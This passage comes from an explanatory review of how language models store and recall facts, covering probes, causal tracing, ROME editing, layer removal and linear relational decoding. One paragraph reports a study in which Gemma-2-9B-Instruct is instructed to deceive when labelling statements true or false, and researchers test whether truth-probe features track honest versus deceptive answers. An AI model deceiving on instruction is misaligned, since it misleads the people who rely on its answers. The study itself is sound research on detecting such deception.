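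relu(v − 2|r − j|) − relu(−v − 2|r − j|)

where relu(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. In the requested block, r equals j and the result is v. In any other block, the MLP subtracts at least 2 from a number that is at most 1, so both terms are 0. Adding the blocks leaves only the code of the requested answer.

The MLP in this model contains no facts. The facts have moved into the embedding table, so the total number of parameters is similar. But a linear probe can now read each answer from the subject's vector.

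#### Tests on small trained models

Ravfogel and colleagues checked whether training finds this kind of solution. They taught one-layer transformers random facts about 4,096 subjects. For 16 relations, 128 dimensions were enough to memorise all 65,536 facts when the embeddings were trainable, but 512 were needed when the embeddings were frozen at random values. Linear probes recovered nearly all the answers from the trained embeddings and performed at chance on the frozen ones. The construction uses 1,153 dimensions, far more than 128, so the trained models must store the answers in overlapping coordinates instead of giving each its own block.

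In another test, they froze a trained model, invented a new set of facts and calculated subject embeddings that encoded them. The frozen MLP answered many questions about the new facts, which is strong evidence that it had learned to select answers rather than store them.

Models that were too small often gave the right subject's answer to a different relation, as if a model asked who owns a company had named its headquarters. With 48 dimensions and 16 relations, accuracy was 59%, and 84% of the errors were of this kind, compared with the 0.37% expected from random errors. The Pythia head that promotes "basketball" when the question is about a country does something similar.

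#### Probes on pretrained models

In a large language model, a name usually spans several tokens, so its facts can't all sit in one embedding. Ravfogel and colleagues expected the structure to form in later layers, at the last token of the subject. For each relation r, they trained a linear map P and a vector b to point from the hidden state h towards the answer's row in the output matrix, W_a, by minimising

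1 − cos(P_r h + b_r, W_a)

They then ranked every token in the vocabulary by its similarity to the predicted direction. Hits@1 is the share of cases in which the first token of the correct answer ranked highest. Unlike an ordinary classifier, this probe could in principle predict an answer absent from its training labels.

The test covered 42 relations for 4,610 people, companies, films, buildings and programming languages. Anthropic's Claude compiled the facts, under instructions to skip any entity it was unsure about. Ravfogel and colleagues also ran a replication on T-REx, a dataset that links Wikipedia text to the Wikidata database, with three of the five models:

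| Model | Hits@1 for people, best layer | That layer | Relative depth of the best layer, all five categories | Hits@1 on T-REx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.578 | 24 of 24 | 1.00 | not tested |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.615 | 12 of 16 | 0.50–1.00 | 0.55 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.651 | 28 of 32 | 0.25–1.00 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.659 | 36 of 40 | 0.30–1.00 | 0.53 |
| Phi-4 | 0.656 | 12 of 40 | 0.30–1.00 | not tested |

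The paper puts the best layer at roughly 50% to 80% of depth, but its results don't support this. Only 4 of the 25 combinations of model and category peak in that range, and 11 peak at the last layer. The curves flatten in the upper layers, so the exact position of each peak probably means little.

The rise before the plateau is more informative, though it starts from a high level. For people, the mean reciprocal rank (the average of 1 divided by the correct token's rank) was 0.44 at the embeddings and reached 0.69 at the best layer, so nearly two thirds of the best layer's score needs no processing by the layers. Some relations, such as gender and century of birth, have few possible answers, and a surname can indicate a person's language or country.

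On T-REx, the probes scored three to four times as high as always guessing the most common answer (0.14 to 0.18). Each model was tested only on facts for which the answer's first token was among its top three predictions. The overall score peaked at about 75% of depth in all three models. However, every peak reported for individual relations falls at a quarter, half, three quarters or the end of the network, so the probes apparently sampled only a few depths, and the agreement between models is less precise than it looks. The probes also used an average over the subject's tokens, so this replication cannot show which token carries the answer.

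A fact can become harder to read at the subject even in a model that recalls it. In a further experiment, Ravfogel and colleagues trained a one-layer language model on sentences about the same facts until it recalled 99.4% of them. Their probes scored 0.71 on the subject's embeddings but only 0.52 after the layer, probably because at the subject the model has to predict the next word of the sentence, which is seldom the answer. The paper acknowledges that the evidence for the geometric account is only correlational in the pretrained models, because the causal tests used the small models.

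### Two-step facts

Some questions require two facts. Completing "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" requires knowing that John Lennon performed "Imagine" and that his spouse was Yoko Ono. Lennon, who is not named in the prompt, is the bridge entity. In the Beats Music prompt, "Music" comes before the question, but here "Imagine" comes after both relations ("spouse" and "performer"), so the hidden state at "Imagine" can already reflect them.

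*Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (2024) was an early test of whether models recall the bridge entity at all, using 45,595 pairs of one-step and two-step prompts. In *Hopping Too Late* (2024), Biran, Gottesman and colleagues looked for the layers where this recall happens. They used Patchscopes, a method that copies a hidden state into a second prompt and has the model generate a description of it. The second prompt contains examples such as "Syria: Syria is a country in the Middle East", followed by a placeholder that the copied state replaces.

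They left out questions that a model could answer without the song or without the first relation. The table gives the average layer at which each entity first appeared, for questions the models answered correctly:

| Model | Layers | Bridge at "Imagine" | Bridge at "is" | Answer at "is" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 11.4 | 14.1 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 12.2 | 13.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 15.3 | 16.2 |
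| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 18.2 | 16.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 14.3 | 13.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 35.2 | 30.7 |

In every model, the bridge appeared at "Imagine" before the answer appeared at "is", the last token. Biran and colleagues conclude that the model completes the first step in early layers, passes the result to the last token and completes the second step later. But in three of the six models, the answer appeared at "is" earlier on average than the bridge did. These averages cover different sets of questions, because Patchscopes detected the bridge at "is" in only 34% to 75% of cases and the answer in 71% to 86%. Even so, the evidence that the steps happen in sequence comes mostly from comparing the two positions.

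#### More than two steps

With longer chains, the order can also reverse across token positions. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied Patchscopes to GPT-J and Llama 3 8B on questions with up to four steps. It found no inversion of the expected order on two-step questions. On four-step questions in Llama 3, the final answer first appeared at the last token at layer 4.2 on average, earlier than the first bridge entity, which appeared at the subject at layer 5.6. In GPT-J, the answer still appeared later than the first bridge entity (layer 9.5 against 5.4), although the paper had only 42 four-step questions for that model.

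Liu and colleagues suggest that the last words of a question can trigger plausible answers before the model has worked through the chain. The inversion could also be partly an artefact of recording the earliest success. If final answers are common names more often than bridges are, they will appear by chance more often in the noisy descriptions that Patchscopes gives for early layers. Filtering out noisy descriptions did not remove the inversion in Llama 3, so chance is less likely to explain all of it.

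Whether a bridge appears also depends on the task. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, used the logit lens on Llama 3 3B. When the model had to give the Spanish word for the opposite of an English word, the English opposite appeared in the middle layers. But the director did not appear at all when the model had to give the birth year of a film's director, even when it answered correctly. Another decoding method gave similar results. Tasks without a visible bridge tended to be those where adding one fixed vector to the input's embedding gave a result close to the answer (r² = 0.65), so the model may have learned a direct link between films and years.

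Models trained specifically on multi-step questions seem to work through them one step at a time. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) used prompts such as "the instructor of the teacher of the advisor of" someone and probed the last token before the answer. It found all the bridge entities there, with those from earlier steps in shallower layers and those from later steps in deeper ones. Training on such questions may create an order that ordinary pretraining doesn't.

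#### Why models fail when they know both facts

Current models still often fail at such questions when they can't write out their reasoning. In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models with reasoning switched off, using only questions for which the model knew every fact needed. The models answered 37% to 64% of two-step questions and at most 12% of four-step questions. When the prompt stated the facts, using invented names, they answered all the two-step questions. These models can therefore combine two facts, but seem to have difficulty retrieving a second fact from the weights after the first. Smaller models can struggle even when the facts are in the prompt. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), this kind of two-step reasoning only began to emerge in the largest models tested, which had 8 billion parameters and were trained on a trillion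 tokens.

According to Biran and colleagues, the model may identify the bridge too late, when the remaining layers no longer hold the second fact. They tested this by copying a hidden state from a later layer into an earlier one at the same position and running the model from there. For 32% to 66% of failed questions, depending on the model and position, at least one pair of layers produced the right answer. But a 32-layer model has up to 496 such pairs, so some might succeed by chance. A comparison with equally many random changes would show how often this happens.

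*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the failure in an 8-layer transformer trained from scratch on artificial facts. The bridge was visible by layer 5. The model could answer new two-step questions if the second fact had appeared in other two-step questions during training, but it stayed near chance if it had seen that fact only on its own. For single facts, a linear map from layer 5 to the final state was almost perfect, which suggests that the upper layers only had to pass on answers the lower layers had already found, and so never learned to look up those facts themselves. When the upper four layers shared their weights with the lower four, the model succeeded on all the test sets.

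According to the theory in *Geometric Factual Recall*, a model that answers two-step questions without intermediate text needs either an MLP that grows with the number of facts or subject vectors that hold the answer to every pair of relations. With 16 relations, each subject vector would have to hold 256 answers instead of 16. Writing out the bridge entity avoids this problem, because once "John Lennon" is in the text, the model can process it like any other subject, starting from the first layer.

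*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) shows that a new fact can reach a model's output without reaching the position where a later reasoning step needs it. Shi fine-tuned models on changed facts, such as a person's new citizenship, and then asked two-step questions, such as who the head of state of that person's country is. The models stated the new facts 97% to 100% of the time but answered only about 30% of the two-step questions. In Qwen2.5-7B, the second step uses the hidden state at the end of a phrase such as "the country of citizenship of" the person, until about layer 24 of 28. At that layer, the state was still closer to the old country than to the new one in 62% of cases. Replacing it with the model's own representation of the new country, at a layer where the second step still uses it, raised accuracy on fill-in-the-blank versions of the questions from 0.21–0.28 to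 about 0.55.

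## Why readable at a layer does not mean stored or used there

Depth profiles invite a practical conclusion. If a probe reads the owner of Beats Music best at layer 20, then layer 20 seems to be where the model keeps that fact, and where an engineer should correct it if Apple sells the company. The argument has five steps:

1. A probe reads the fact best from the hidden states after layer L.
2. Information is most readable where the model holds it.
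3. So the weights of layer L store the fact.
4. The best place to change a fact is where the model stores it.
5. So an edit should change the weights of layer L.

Many probe curves are nearly flat at the top, so L is often poorly defined. Even a sharp peak would not show that the model stores the information there, because a probe reads the residual stream, where the outputs of all earlier layers accumulate. If the weights of layer 6 supply the owner, a probe may find it at layer 7, 20 or 30, unless a layer in between cancels it. It may be easiest to read at layer 20 only because the layers in between have strengthened it or removed something that obscured it. In the small transformers that Ravfogel and colleagues trained, the embedding table held the facts, so no layer stored them.

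To find out which weights matter, researchers have to intervene in the model.

### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced the best-known method, causal tracing. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should continue with "Seattle", it takes three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally, and the researchers save every hidden state.
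2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of "Space Needle", with three times the standard deviation of ordinary embeddings. The model usually no longer answers "Seattle".
3. In the restored run, they add the same noise but overwrite one hidden state, at one token and one layer, with its clean copy. The model computes everything after that point as usual.

The indirect effect of the restored state is the probability it brings back:

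IE = P_restored(Seattle) − P_corrupted(Seattle)

Across 1,000 statements in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the state at the last token of the subject after layer 15 of 48 recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring states at the end of the prompt also had large effects in the last layers, as expected so close to the answer. When Meng and colleagues restored only the MLP outputs at the subject's last token, they recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Restoring a single module's output has little effect, so this kind of tracing restores several neighbouring layers together, often five or ten, which makes the location less precise.

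Meng and colleagues then tested whether the effect of restoring a clean hidden state at the subject depended on the MLPs. They restored the state as before, but held the MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted values. States from the lowest layers lost their effect, while states from higher layers kept most of theirs. Holding attention at its corrupted values produced no such change from low to high layers. The middle MLPs' outputs at the subject therefore contribute to the answer. Meng and colleagues proposed that these MLPs store facts, taking in a representation of the subject and outputting its properties, which attention later copies to the end of the prompt.

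Tracing gives better evidence about storage than a probe can, but the layer it identifies can change with the wording of the prompt. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), tracing placed the Eiffel Tower's location at layer 16 for the wording "is in the middle of", at layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and at layer 20 for "remains the most iconic structure in". These are selected examples, and the last prompt is a slightly different question. Still, rephrasing a question does not change where a fact is stored in the weights.

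### Editing as a test of location

Meng and colleagues tested their account by rewriting facts in the weights. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), treats the second matrix of an MLP, W, as a lookup table. Given a key vector k that identifies a subject, the matrix returns a value vector v = Wk that carries the subject's properties. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME does the following:

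1. It runs the model on short texts that end in "Space Needle" and averages the vectors that W receives at the last token of the name. The average is the key k\*.
2. It searches for an MLP output v\* that makes the model answer "Paris" but changes its predictions after "Space Needle is a" as little as possible.
3. It adds a correction to the matrix:

W_new = W + (v\* − Wk\*)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

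C summarises the keys in Wikipedia text. Multiplying W_new by k\* gives exactly v\*, and the factor C⁻¹ limits the change for other keys.

Meng and colleagues tested ROME in GPT-2 XL on 7,500 false facts from their Counterfact dataset. After the edit, the new object was more probable than the original for nearly all the edited prompts and for 96.4% of rephrased ones. For similar subjects, which the edit should not affect, the original object was more probable in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before any edit. Edits generalised best when made at the subject's last token and around layer 18, close to the peak from tracing. They took this as confirmation that the middle MLPs store the facts.

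A successful edit at layer 18 does not show that the original fact was stored there. Meng and colleagues conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store any fact equally well. If they are right, an edit can insert a new fact into a layer that never stored the old one.

#### Tracing barely predicts where edits work

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) compared tracing and editing fact by fact instead of on average. They took 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly, traced each one, and edited each one separately at nine layers. Tracing placed many facts outside layers 4 to 9, such as at layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, although editing methods usually target layers 4 to 9. They scored each edit by how much it raised the probability of the new object, as a share of the largest possible rise.

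If edits work best where the model stores a fact, a layer with a large tracing effect should be a good place to edit that fact. At layer 6, the standard choice for GPT-J, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most layers it was close to zero. Hase and colleagues also fitted regressions to predict edit success:

| Information given to the regression | Variance in edit success explained |
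|---|---|
| Tracing effect at the edited layer | 1.6% |
| Which layer was edited | 94.7% |
| Both | 94.8% |

The table exaggerates the contrast, because ROME averaged over 96% of the maximum score at every tested layer except the last. Most of the variance is therefore probably the difference between the last layer and the rest, which leaves little for tracing to predict. Hase and colleagues' other experiments left more for tracing to explain. They used other editing methods, including ordinary fine-tuning of one or five layers, and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening the correct answer. Across these conditions, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most when the goal was to make the model give the correct answer despite a noised subject, which closely resembles tracing's own set-up.

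This result is evidence against the idea that the best place to change a fact is where the model stores it, assuming that tracing correctly locates the storage. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute, a hypothesis they summarise as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." For example, a strong "Paris" signal from an edit at layer 6 stays in the residual stream and may outweigh the "Seattle" signal that layers 16 to 20 add.

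#### Edits at random places

Wang and Veitch (2025) show in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* that a successful edit can look like strong evidence for a location and still be misleading. They replicated an earlier experiment that used probes to identify 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in Alpaca-7B as the location of truthfulness. Adding a "truthful" direction to the outputs of these heads made the model's answers more truthful, while doing the same to 16 random heads often had no noticeable effect.

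Wang and Veitch then replaced the fixed direction with the best edit that training could find for a given set of heads. At the 16 chosen heads, this worked about as well as training the whole model to be truthful, but it often worked just as well at 16 random heads. When they tried 24 random heads one at a time, five were enough on their own, and none of the five had high probe accuracy. The original advantage of the chosen heads came partly from the editing method, which derived its directions from the same activations as the probes. Truthfulness is a general behaviour, but the same control applies to individual facts. An edit is evidence that a fact is stored or used at a location only if equally good edits elsewhere fail.

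#### What remains of tracing

Hase and colleagues argue that causal tracing and editing answer different questions, not that tracing is wrong. Tracing finds where the activations carry information about a fact during a run, and editing finds where a change to the weights alters the model's output. Neither answer follows from the other, so a failed prediction about edits doesn't refute a tracing result, and a successful edit doesn't confirm one. The latter point undercuts the argument that Meng and colleagues made from ROME.

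Tracing does seem to identify the right token. On average, edits work best at the last token of the subject, where the early peak in tracing occurs. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, found the same in models that fill in masked words in any order and can read the whole prompt at every position. Editing after the subject was much less effective. The best layers for editing overlapped with those from tracing but did not match them exactly, so Park and Jo chose layers by testing them.

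Editing may benefit little from locating each fact. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (Datta, Liu and Chhabra, 2026) compared editing each fact at its own best layer with editing all of them at one fixed layer. In GPT-2 XL, on a set of question-answering facts, the best layers scored 1.0000 and the fixed layer 0.9993. The largest gaps were on biographical text. In Gemma3-12B, the best layers scored 0.930 there and the fixed layer 0.854, although the first score is biased upward because each best layer was chosen after seeing the results. A layer chosen by tracing scored only 0.682 in the same comparison.

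Datta and colleagues also found that layers chosen by tracing did better than randomly chosen ones, though a gradient-based method usually did better still. This is compatible with Hase and colleagues' result. Averaged over many facts, tracing results may provide some information about which layers of a model respond well to edits, even if they provide almost none about which layer suits a particular fact.

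Editing papers still use tracing. *Moir* (2026) selects its layers by tracing six models and reports that the peak in Qwen3 moved from layer 8 to layer 14 after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. This training seems unlikely to have moved the model's stored facts by six layers. A simpler explanation is that it changed how the model processes the prompt.

### Three tests on 17 models

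The early tracing work used GPT models. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, extended it to 17 models from the GPT, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families, with 100 facts that the models predicted correctly. They ran three tests at the last token of the subject:

- Restoration: put clean attention or MLP outputs back into a corrupted run, as in causal tracing.
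- Severing: restore a clean state but hold one module at its corrupted value, and measure how much of the restored effect disappears.
- Knockout: set the outputs of attention or the MLPs to zero in five consecutive layers of a normal run. The measure is Geva and colleagues' attributes rate, adapted to count words that are close in meaning as well as exact matches.

In most GPT and Llama models, all three tests pointed to the early MLPs. In Qwen models, and in DeepSeek models built on Qwen, restoration gave early attention a large effect. Knocking out early attention also caused a substantial drop in most of the Qwen models. Choe and colleagues conclude that these models recall facts mainly through early attention. But their severing test gave a different result. The table shows how much of the effect disappeared when they severed the layers where it was most concentrated:

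| Model | Attention severed | MLP severed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31.3% | 69.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10.8% | 89.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8.3% | 83.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | −0.1% | 83.6% |

By this test, MLPs matter more than attention in every model family. Choe and colleagues argue that severing underestimates attention because information can take another route when one is blocked, and they give more weight to the knockouts. Severing may underestimate attention, but the knockouts, like the original attributes rate, measure association with the subject rather than recall of the answer.

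The conflict could also arise because attention and the MLPs play different roles. Early attention in Qwen may supply information about the subject's identity that the MLPs need to look up its properties. Restoring attention would then improve recall and removing it would impair recall, but severing it would have little effect once the restored state already contained that information. Early attention would therefore be necessary for recall without storing any facts.

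The pattern also has exceptions. Early attention contributes in GPT-2 Large. In Llama-3.2-3B, the knockout results suggest that early attention matters, but restoring it has no clear effect. Results for the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model built on Qwen were inconsistent. Park and Jo traced Qwen2.5-7B and found that its main early site was in the MLPs, with attention secondary.

Choe and colleagues could not find the cause of the difference between families. The Qwen pattern persisted for single-token subjects, so it doesn't come only from attention assembling long names. MLP size, the number of attention heads and vocabulary size didn't separate the families either. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) links a related difference to the type of attention. Removing one component disabled most of the factual recall it measured in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but Pythia-1.4B required removing 50. Qwen's attention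 heads share some of their computations in groups, unlike Pythia's. But the Llama models that Choe and colleagues tested also share them, and most of those models rely on early MLPs.

### Removing whole layers

A blunter test is to delete a layer and see what the model can no longer do. In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) removed layers from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and tested the models on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. Their two main scoring methods were likelihood scoring, which compares the probabilities the model gives to the permitted answers, and generation scoring, which lets the model write until it reaches an answer.

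Only the first few layers seemed to matter under likelihood scoring, but removing middle or deep layers also caused substantial losses under generation scoring. The questions and models were the same, so this difference comes from the scoring. A damaged model may still rank the correct option first among four. When it has to generate an answer, it can also fail by becoming incoherent or breaking the required format, and an error in one token can cause an error in the next. A loss under generation scoring therefore does not necessarily mean that the deleted layer held any knowledge.

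Song and colleagues nevertheless conclude that knowledge and retrieval sit in shallow layers and reasoning in deeper ones. Their evidence for knowledge includes HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense. Removing early layers of Llama-3.1-8B lowered accuracy on this test by up to 0.3, while removing later ones had almost no effect. On a task of retrieving the value for a given key, only removals among the first few layers lowered accuracy, by up to 0.8. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems used to test reasoning, removing layer 6, 23 or 35 of Qwen3-8B lowered accuracy by about 0.5 or more.

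But they scored the knowledge and retrieval tasks by likelihood and GSM8K by generation. The apparent difference in depth between knowledge and reasoning could therefore come from the scoring method, since the MMLU results show that scoring alone can produce such a difference. MathQA, a mathematics test scored by likelihood, provides a partial check. Its losses extended into the middle layers, as the reasoning account predicts, but were small, at most 0.08.

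HellaSwag and key-value retrieval are also poor tests of stored facts, since neither requires a model to recall something like who owns a company. Removing the first layers may cause general damage because every later layer depends on their output, so the model would probably fail at almost any task without them.

### Readable before it is used

*Evolution of LLM Stages*, a small exploratory study by Gandikota, Loftus and colleagues at the Bau Lab, compared the layer where probes could predict a model's answer with the layer where interventions affected it. They report that the answer was readable 7 to 9 layers before the model used it. The write-up gives no sample sizes or control scores for the probes, so the size of the gap is only suggestive. Gandikota and colleagues suspect that the probes may pick up any difference that separates the examples, and they could not explain why the interventions'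 effect peaked so strongly.

Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, found a gap in the opposite direction. In each pretrained model tested, probe accuracy peaked several layers deeper than the layer where deleting the probe's direction did the most damage. The tasks were simple, such as tracking whether a string contains an odd number of ones, and the models had at most 410 million parameters. Both findings can be right, since one concerns where information first becomes readable and the other where it is most readable. A model could start using the information between those two layers. In either case, the layer where a probe works best is a poor guide to the layer where the information affects the output.

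### Erasing and swapping what the probe reads

The most direct way to test use is to change the very information that the probe reads. If w is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, a researcher can erase the component of the hidden state along it:

h′ = h − (w · h)w

Or the researcher can swap in the component from another prompt:

h′ = h + (w · h_other − w · h)w

After the intervention, the model finishes its run. *Understanding AI from the Inside* explains that erasing information tests whether it is necessary for the behaviour, while patching it in tests whether it is enough to produce the behaviour. For a fact with many possible answers, the probe has several directions, and the researcher changes all of them. Replacing the owner component for Beats Music with the one for YouTube should make the model answer "Google". This prediction is more specific than a fall in accuracy, which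 any kind of damage could cause.

#### When erasing changes nothing

Jiang shows that erasing what a probe reads can leave a model's answers unchanged even when the model uses that information. Suppose a hidden state contains the same label twice, h = (y, y), and the probe reads the first copy. Erasing that copy disables the probe, but the model and a new probe can still use the second. In Jiang's experiments, a new probe trained after the erasure almost always recovered the original accuracy. In one model, accuracy was 0.987 before the erasure and 0.988 with the new probe. The information was still in the hidden state, so the unchanged answers could not show whether the model needed it.

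*Amnesic Probing* (2020) uses a more thorough method, iterative nullspace projection. It trains a probe, removes its direction, trains another probe on what is left, and repeats this until no linear probe can predict the label. When Jiang applied this method to two pretrained models, they lost 71% and 89% of their above-chance accuracy. Deleting the same number of random directions reduced it by less than 3%. Most of the models' performance on the task therefore depended on representations that had looked unimportant when Jiang erased a single direction.

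Removing many directions from a hidden state can damage other information. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) shows that iterative projection also makes random changes to hidden states, and that mean projection and LEACE are more selective. A fall in accuracy should therefore be compared with the fall caused by random deletions of the same size.

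Later layers can also rebuild what an erasure removes. To prevent this, *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) removed a direction found at layer 40 from all 80 layers of a model. The direction was for an unwanted style of response, not a fact. Removing it cut these responses from 21 to 9 out of 50 in one half of the data and from 23 to 5 in the other. Removing a random direction changed the wording of most responses but not the behaviour.

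Even after a complete erasure, unchanged answers show only that, on these prompts, the model does not need the linearly readable form of the information at that token and layer. It may use a nonlinear form, which these methods leave in place, or a copy at another token. By a late layer, attention may already have moved information about the owner of Beats Music from "Music" to the end of the prompt, so erasing it at "Music" would not change the answer even though the model used it there in an earlier layer. Unchanged answers also do not show which weights store the fact.

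#### When the answer does change

A changed answer shows that something along the direction affects the output, but some of what the probe reads may have no effect. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined this for a truth probe at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The model labeled factual statements as true or false while instructed to deceive. They split the hidden states into features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. They then ranked the features twice, by alignment with the probe and by influence on the model's choice between "True" and "False".

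Only 2 of the top 16 features appeared in both rankings. Removing features that ranked high in both changed 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on the number removed. Removing features that only the probe used changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. The difference between shared and probe-only features was smaller when the researchers chose features on half of the data and tested them on the other half. Removing shared features then changed 12.2% of the answers, and removing probe-only features changed 8.5%.

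Even the shared features did not control whether answers were honest or deceptive. On 800 statements, removing them changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True", and accuracy did not improve. The features affect the output mostly by making "True" more likely, whether or not the statement is true.

Swapping has a similar weakness, because a successful swap shows only that the model can respond to the new value, not that it normally relies on the old one. Jiang cites earlier work by Makelov and colleagues in which a swap changed the output as if the model had read a different value, but did so through a pathway that is dormant in normal runs. To show normal reliance, a researcher also needs an erasure that lowers accuracy and a refitted probe that confirms the information has gone. A failed swap may mean that the direction is irrelevant to the answer, but the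 swap may also have come too late, been made at the wrong token, or left other copies of the old value in place.

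## Why some facts become linearly accessible and others do not

A model can answer a question correctly even when a linear method fails to recover the answer from the subject's hidden state. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023) found in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* that GPT-J could name the chief executives of 69 companies in their dataset. Their linear method reproduced fewer than 6% of the model's answers about chief executives, compared with 78% of its answers about which sport an athlete plays. Researchers have since studied whether the kind of fact, the subject's name or the training text explains such differences.

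### One linear map per relation

GPT-J continues the prompt "Miles Davis plays the" with "trumpet". Let s be the hidden state at the last token of "Miles Davis" after a middle layer, and let o be the final hidden state at the end of the prompt, from which the model predicts "trumpet". With the rest of the prompt fixed, o is some complicated function F of s. Hernandez and colleagues tested whether one affine map, a matrix multiplication plus a constant vector, could replace F for every subject of a relation:

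F(s) ≈ βWs + b

They calculate W from the model's Jacobian J, a matrix of the rates at which each number in o changes when each number in s changes slightly. They average over eight example subjects:

W = mean of J_i

b = mean of (F(s_i) − J_i s_i)

If F were exactly affine, every J_i would be the same and the map would be exact with β = 1. In practice, W underestimates how much o changes from one subject to another, so β is set above 1 to scale W up. For GPT-J, using β = 2.25 raised the map's average agreement with the model from 0.43 to 0.59.

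They scored each map in two ways:

- Faithfulness is the share of new subjects for which the map and the full model give the same top-ranked token.
- Causality is the share of successful edits. To turn Miles Davis into a guitarist, they take the final state o′ for a guitarist, Cat Stevens, and add W†(o′ − o) to s, where W† is an approximate inverse of W. The edit succeeds if the model now answers "guitar".

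In GPT-J, faithfulness exceeded 60% for almost half of the 47 relations tested, which covered facts, common sense, word forms and social biases. The maps worked for over 80% of countries when predicting the largest city, but for under 30% of stars when predicting the constellation. Causality was higher than faithfulness for almost all relations, so a map can supply a useful direction for an edit even where it predicts answers poorly. *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025) found that for relations between forms of a word, Ws alone, without the constant b, did nearly as well as the full map.

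#### How the map differs from a probe

Hernandez and colleagues derive the map from the model's own computation, so unlike a probe, it needs no training apart from a search for β and a layer. They test how well the map predicts the model's answers, using only facts that the model gets right.

High faithfulness implies that the answers are linearly accessible, since the map followed by the output matrix is a linear readout, apart from normalisation. Low faithfulness is harder to interpret, because the later layers may process different subjects so differently that an average of eight Jacobians describes none of them well, while a probe trained on thousands of examples could still find the answer. Linear regression did worse than the map, but it also had only eight examples. An ordinary classifier can't settle this for chief executives, because the same person is seldom the answer twice, but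 a probe like the one Ravfogel and colleagues used might succeed where the map fails.

The map can also reveal an answer that the model does not give. Each of 11,891 prompts stated a falsehood twice, such as "The capital of England is Oslo", and then began the sentence a third time. GPT-J almost always repeated the falsehood, and gave the true answer only 2% of the time. Applied at the subject's last mention, the map ranked the true answer first 54% of the time.

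#### The choice of layer

For the sport an athlete plays, the map worked from layer 7 to layer 17 of GPT-J's 28 layers, and then its faithfulness fell steeply. Hernandez and colleagues suspected that the late layers replace information about the athlete with information needed to predict the next word, "plays". They tested this with prompts that left out the relation, such as "LeBron James basketball Roger Federer tennis Lionel Messi", where the sport comes directly after the name. With these prompts, faithfulness kept improving in the later layers, so the late drop depends on how the prompt continues. For the chief executive of a company, no layer gave a good map.

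*Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (2026) used a different kind of probe to test for linear relations in two models. It found that relations about language appeared in early layers, while those about truth peaked in intermediate layers. Rewording the query had only a slight effect.

#### Which relations work

Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, repeated the measurement on OLMo 3 7B, with 28 relations whose subjects are named entities. The table shows nine of them:

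| Relation | Faithfulness | Average number of subjects per object |
|---|---|---|
| Athlete's sport | 0.95 | 63.6 |
| Country's largest city | 0.92 | 1.0 |
| Country's capital | 0.88 | 1.0 |
| Company's headquarters | 0.54 | 4.1 |
| Star's constellation | 0.47 | 11.7 |
| Country's currency | 0.40 | 1.3 |
| Person's father | 0.07 | 1.0 |
| Person's mother | 0.07 | 1.0 |
| Company's chief executive | 0.05 | 1.0 |

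Hernandez and colleagues noticed that the relations that scored worst have names of people or companies as answers, and suggested that there are too many such names for a model to encode linearly at one layer. The table partly supports this, but capitals score much higher than currencies, although both relations have nearly as many answers as subjects. Across all 28 relations, the number of subjects per answer correlated only weakly with faithfulness (0.36). The scores for capitals and largest cities are rough, because each rests on fewer than ten test items.

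Some of the scores reflect the tokenizer more than the facts. Both studies compare only the first token of the answer, and OLMo 3 gave "University" as the first token for 54 of the 91 people in the relation about where someone studied. The relations for US presidents' birth years and election years at first had perfect faithfulness because the map and the model both predicted the space before the year. After Rohweder and colleagues corrected this, the scores fell to 0.74 and 0.79.

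### Co-occurrence in the training text

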